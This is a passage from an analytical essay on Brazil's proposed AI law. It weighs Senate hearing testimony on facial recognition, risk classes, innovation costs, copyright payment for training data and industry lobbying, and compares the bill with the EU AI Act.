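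The Senate's text would still be better than no national rule. Police could not lawfully scan a protest just to record who attended, which is one of the uses that worry da Hora. But they could scan the same protest for people with warrants, and protesters couldn't tell which kind of scan was taking place. The ban also covers only real-time identification, so it doesn't stop police from searching recorded footage. The EU law permits such searches too, but generally requires authorisation and forbids untargeted use.

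Santos's case would probably have fallen under the warrant exception. Her main protection would have been the requirement that the responsible official review the system's result. The original bill stated that this review must come before any action against the person, and the Chamber should make the final law equally clear.

### Whether the risk lies in the technology or its use

At the 2023 hearing, Gustavo Zaniboni of govDADOS objected to the bill classifying biometrics as high-risk in advance. He argued that the law should judge the use rather than the technology and, according to Senado Federal's transcript, described three levels of risk. Using facial recognition to monitor people's social behaviour in open spaces would be an extreme risk, which the law might prohibit. Searching for people for public security would be an intermediate risk that required precautions against bias. Unlocking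 a phone with biometrics, as he did himself, would carry "zero risk".

Zaniboni is right that one label can't suit all three. The original bill classed "biometric identification systems" as high-risk without making clear whether that included a phone verifying its owner. The Senate's text largely meets his objection. Its ban depends on where and how someone uses the technology, and its high-risk class excludes biometric authentication that only confirms someone is a particular person.

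"Zero risk" is an overstatement, because a person whose face the system fails to recognise can lose access to money if a bank or benefits office offers no other way to log in. Zaniboni's first two levels are also hard to separate in practice. To find one wanted person, cameras must scan everyone who walks past, and the same equipment can record where all of them went. The two uses differ in which searches the police may run, what data they keep and who checks them, so a law that permits the intermediate use has to control all three.

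Da Hora did not endorse the bill's risk classes in either of her Senate appearances. She supported regulation in 2023, when the Senate was considering the original bill, but did not discuss how the bill sorted AI systems. Judging a system by its use fits her emphasis on social context, but her 2026 position is incompatible with the warrant exception, no matter how carefully the police apply it.

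## Regulation, innovation and foreign models

In October 2023 da Hora told senators it was "disinformation" to say the AI bill could paralyse science and technology in Brazil. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, she said the country had enough experience to know that technical progress must go with citizens' rights. She called such rules part of building and continuing "a true democracy".

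She also said that researchers at USP (the University of São Paulo), Unicamp and PUC-Rio had tried to develop AI from Brazil's own context, sometimes with the governments of the day, but that political and business interests had diverted those efforts. In her view, nobody should therefore portray Brazil as lacking the people, research or infrastructure for a debate on AI.

Da Hora didn't name the projects or say who had diverted them, so her account is hard to check. "Disinformation" is also too strong a word, because the claim that a law will slow research is a forecast, which can be wrong without being dishonest. The two computer scientists who spoke after her had more modest worries.

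### Good rules and a weak industry

André de Carvalho, who directed a computing institute at USP and spoke for the Brazilian Computer Society, wanted rules that prevent abuse but feared that Brazil would have excellent AI rules and no strong AI of its own. According to his figures, Brazil ranked 35th in an international AI index and 21st for talent. It trained slightly fewer AI specialists than the Netherlands, which has less than a tenth of Brazil's population, and it was losing both graduates and professors to jobs abroad.

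Some of de Carvalho's evidence supports da Hora. A 2018 report by Tsinghua University in Beijing ranked USP fifth in the world by number of leading AI researchers. But USP had about 60 of them, and de Carvalho said they could not give the whole country a leading role. A month after the hearing, the Academia Brasileira de Ciências, the national academy of sciences, published *Recomendações para o avanço da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), which begins with a diagnosis of the "technological gap" between Brazil and other countries. Brazil clearly has capable researchers, but da Hora's inclusion of infrastructure is harder to defend, unless she meant only the infrastructure needed to hold the debate.

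None of this shows that regulation does harm. Brazil had no AI law in 2023, so an AI law can't explain why it had fallen behind. Diogo Cortiz, who had also been on da Hora's 2022 panel, told the same hearing that the national AI strategy had no budget, no well-defined targets and no mention of the Portuguese language. In July 2024 the government announced a new plan worth 23 billion reais. If the government provides the money, that will do more to address de Carvalho's complaint than a lighter law could.

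### Italy's ban and Hollywood's bargain

Marcelo Finger, a professor of computer science at USP, argued that bans don't work. Italy had banned ChatGPT that year and then reversed the decision, which he called a tremendous failure.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and let it return about four weeks later. By then OpenAI had met some of the regulator's demands by adding privacy information, an age check and a way for users to object to AI training on their data. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days before recovering, and that more Italians used tools to bypass internet blocks. These findings support Finger's view of blanket bans on popular tools. The Brazilian bill would ban a short list of uses and leave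 chatbots legal.

Finger preferred the agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, under which both sides could use AI. A studio could give its writers an AI draft to develop, but had to pay them as if they had written it themselves. He thought existing copyright law had made the deal possible by giving both sides a framework. A studio can't hold the copyright in a script written entirely by AI, so it still needs writers. The dispute over the manipulation of actors' images, where he found the law less clear, was still open, which makes his example a better argument for legislation than against it.

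### What business objected to

In November 2023, business associations in the Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial complained that the Senate was moving too fast and paying too little attention to what other countries were doing. They did so in an open letter, *A regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil deve levar em conta* (2023). One signatory was camara-e.net, a trade body whose members, according to Congresso em Foco, include Facebook, Google and TikTok. Da Hora has sat on TikTok's safety council, but she took the opposite side from camara-e.net on this question.

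Brasil de Fato reported that the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta were still resisting the bill in December 2024. The outlet also said that an earlier attempt at a committee vote had failed partly because of lobbying by CNI and technology companies. The digital-rights group Data Privacy Brasil supported the rapporteur's text as an attempt to balance innovation and rights, despite what it saw as setbacks for workers. Its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) called the pressure from industry extremely worrying.

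Copyright was one of the main disputes. The bill would make developers pay for protected works used to train commercial AI systems. On 3 December 2024, business groups wrote to the senators about these rules and Brazil's competitiveness (Brasscom, *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil*, 2024). Their concern is reasonable, because a large foreign company can train its models in another country, while a Brazilian start-up may be unable to. But authors also have a claim to payment when a company profits from their work, and Congress could adjust the price for small developers without abolishing it.

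Business won some concessions. André Lucas Fernandes, a researcher and digital-rights campaigner, told Brasil de Fato that senators had moved many systems out of the high-risk class and turned obligations into "good practices". A proposal since submitted to the Chamber would go further by excluding low- and medium-risk uses, reducing impact assessments and letting sector rules prevail over general ones.

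### Would clear rules help innovation?

At the 2023 hearing, Fernandes spoke after de Carvalho and Finger, though he didn't answer them by name. He argued that companies can innovate with more confidence under a known law than without one. He added that good developers already document their work, from the first idea to the launch, because this helps them correct errors and reduces costs.

He is right about documentation, but a law makes innovation more predictable only if companies can tell whether it applies to them. Gustavo Zaniboni gave the senators the example of screening job applicants, which a company can do with a simple keyword search, with AI that interprets CVs before an ordinary formula scores them, or with a trained model that makes the whole decision. The keyword search isn't AI, so a company might choose it to avoid the law, even if the search treated applicants worse.

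The Senate's text protects research more than talk of paralysis suggests, because Article 1 exempts the research, testing and development of AI systems before they reach the market. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) concluded that requiring companies to make a preliminary assessment of their own systems' risk class would not affect innovation at all. That is too strong, because companies decide what to develop partly by how much it will cost to bring to market. According to CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, the bill also provides for different criteria for small firms and start-ups that promote national technology, and simplified rules for some research projects.

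There is little direct evidence of what the bill would cost. An undated study by ITS Rio examined 110 Brazilian AI projects and found that 35% could count as high-risk under the bill, compared with 18% in a similar European study of the EU AI Act. The samples differ, and the European researchers could not classify another 40% of their systems, so the figures don't show that Brazil's rules are twice as broad. The Brazilian share also depends on the version of the bill. Neither figure measures financial costs or lost products.

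There is better evidence on the effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. These findings may not apply to hospitals or banks, and they leave out the value of the privacy that users gained. But they make it hard to maintain that rules of this kind have no effect on innovation, so although da Hora was right to reject "paralysis", she would have been wrong to promise that the bill would not hinder innovation at all.

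### Foreign companies and a "very Brazilian" approach

In her May 2022 evidence, da Hora was more concerned with technology companies than with the law. She said most of the companies facing public questions about AI were not Brazilian and that their "business rules" came from another culture. In software, business rules are the conditions that determine what a product does, such as when an app locks a user out. She said a company's Brazilian staff may understand local problems, but they work within frameworks designed elsewhere. She added that she didn't mean this as nationalism.

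On the same panel, Rodolfo Avelino, a professor at the São Paulo college Insper, described the commercial side of this dependence. He said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and that smaller Brazilian firms would be practically hostage to such companies' AI services. He wanted the state, as a large buyer of technology, to look first for Brazilian suppliers.

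Strict rules could strengthen the foreign companies that worry da Hora, a difficulty she didn't discuss. A start-up in Recife can't spread the cost of lawyers and audits over billions of users, as Google can. This is why the bill's concessions to small firms matter so much.

Da Hora thought it was "great" to look at foreign laws, including Europe's, and accepted that other countries were further ahead in the debate. But according to Senado Federal's transcript, she wanted Brazil to deal with AI's limits in a "very Brazilian" way because it faced dilemmas specific to its culture. Her main example was unequal access to digital tools and education, which she said was no longer a problem in the countries the panel had discussed. That isn't true of Europe, where Eurostat found in 2023 that only 56% of people aged 16 to 74 had basic digital skills. She spoke two years before the EU adopted its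 AI Act, so she was praising a law still in preparation.

She didn't say what a very Brazilian law would contain. Bruno Miragem, a consumer law specialist, gave the Commission of Jurists a small example that afternoon when he warned against translating the European term "interested parties" literally, because it could cover almost anyone and wasn't an established term in Brazilian law. He recommended using Brazil's own legal concepts and keeping definitions consistent with the country's data protection law.

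### What the bill borrows from Europe

The table leaves out biometrics.

| | Senate's text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk classes** | Bans "excessive" risks, sets strict duties for high-risk uses and light rules for the rest | Bans "unacceptable" risks, sets strict duties for high-risk uses and disclosure duties for tools such as chatbots |
| **Individual rights** | Information, privacy and non-discrimination for everyone; explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk uses | Complaints to an authority; explanation of certain high-risk decisions |
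| **Liability** | Consumer and civil codes apply; judges can shift the burden of proof to the company | No rules on compensation; a separate EU law covers defective software |
| **Supervision** | ANPD coordinates the sector regulators | National authorities; the European Commission supervises general-purpose models |
| **Maximum fines** | 50 million reais per violation or, for companies, 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses; €15 million or 3% for most other violations |

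Brazil's AI bill takes its risk classes and much of its high-risk list from Europe. The rest of its structure draws more on Brazil's data protection law. Lucas Borges de Carvalho, of the data protection authority ANPD, told the 2023 hearing that the bill mirrored that law in its focus on rights, its reporting of security incidents and its penalties. Brazil had modelled the data protection law largely on the GDPR, so this part of the bill also has European origins.

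The EU Act and the Brazilian bill differ less on individual rights than they appear to. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* points out that the EU Act spreads protections for affected people throughout its text, while the Brazilian bill groups them together. A European job applicant rejected solely by software can also use the GDPR to demand human review. Brazil's data protection law already allows people to request a review of fully automated decisions, but doesn't require a person to carry it out. The bill would add that requirement for high-risk systems.

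Fines differ much more. A fine of 7 per cent of worldwide turnover would seriously threaten a company like Google, but a fine of 50 million reais (about €8 million) would not. The power to suspend an AI system in Brazil would matter far more to the foreign companies da Hora had in mind.

Brazil's main addition is the duty to pay for copyrighted training material. EU law generally lets companies copy works for training unless the owner objects. The bill also requires impact assessments for high-risk systems in general, while the EU Act requires similar assessments mainly from public bodies, banks and insurers. According to FIEMG, the bill also defines indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a particular group at a disadvantage. This definition suits Brazil, where software can disadvantage Black people without recording anyone's race.

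Europe's timetable has become less certain. The EU's bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models that August. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the necessary technical standards weren't ready. They would then apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On either timetable, Brazil can't yet learn much from Europe about what these duties cost. Brazil's bill also leaves many details to regulators, so those details could be late too.

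Other Brazilian writers have since continued the argument. Albino (2026), in *Regular a IA é disputar quem organiza o nosso futuro*, argued that Brazil could write rules that engage with foreign models from its own circumstances instead of copying them, which is close to da Hora's position in 2022. Xavier (2026), in *Política de IA não pode se limitar à regulação*, wanted governments to combine the protection of rights with infrastructure, data, training and technological capacity, much as de Carvalho had in 2023. Even a law designed for Brazil's circumstances could provide only part of this.
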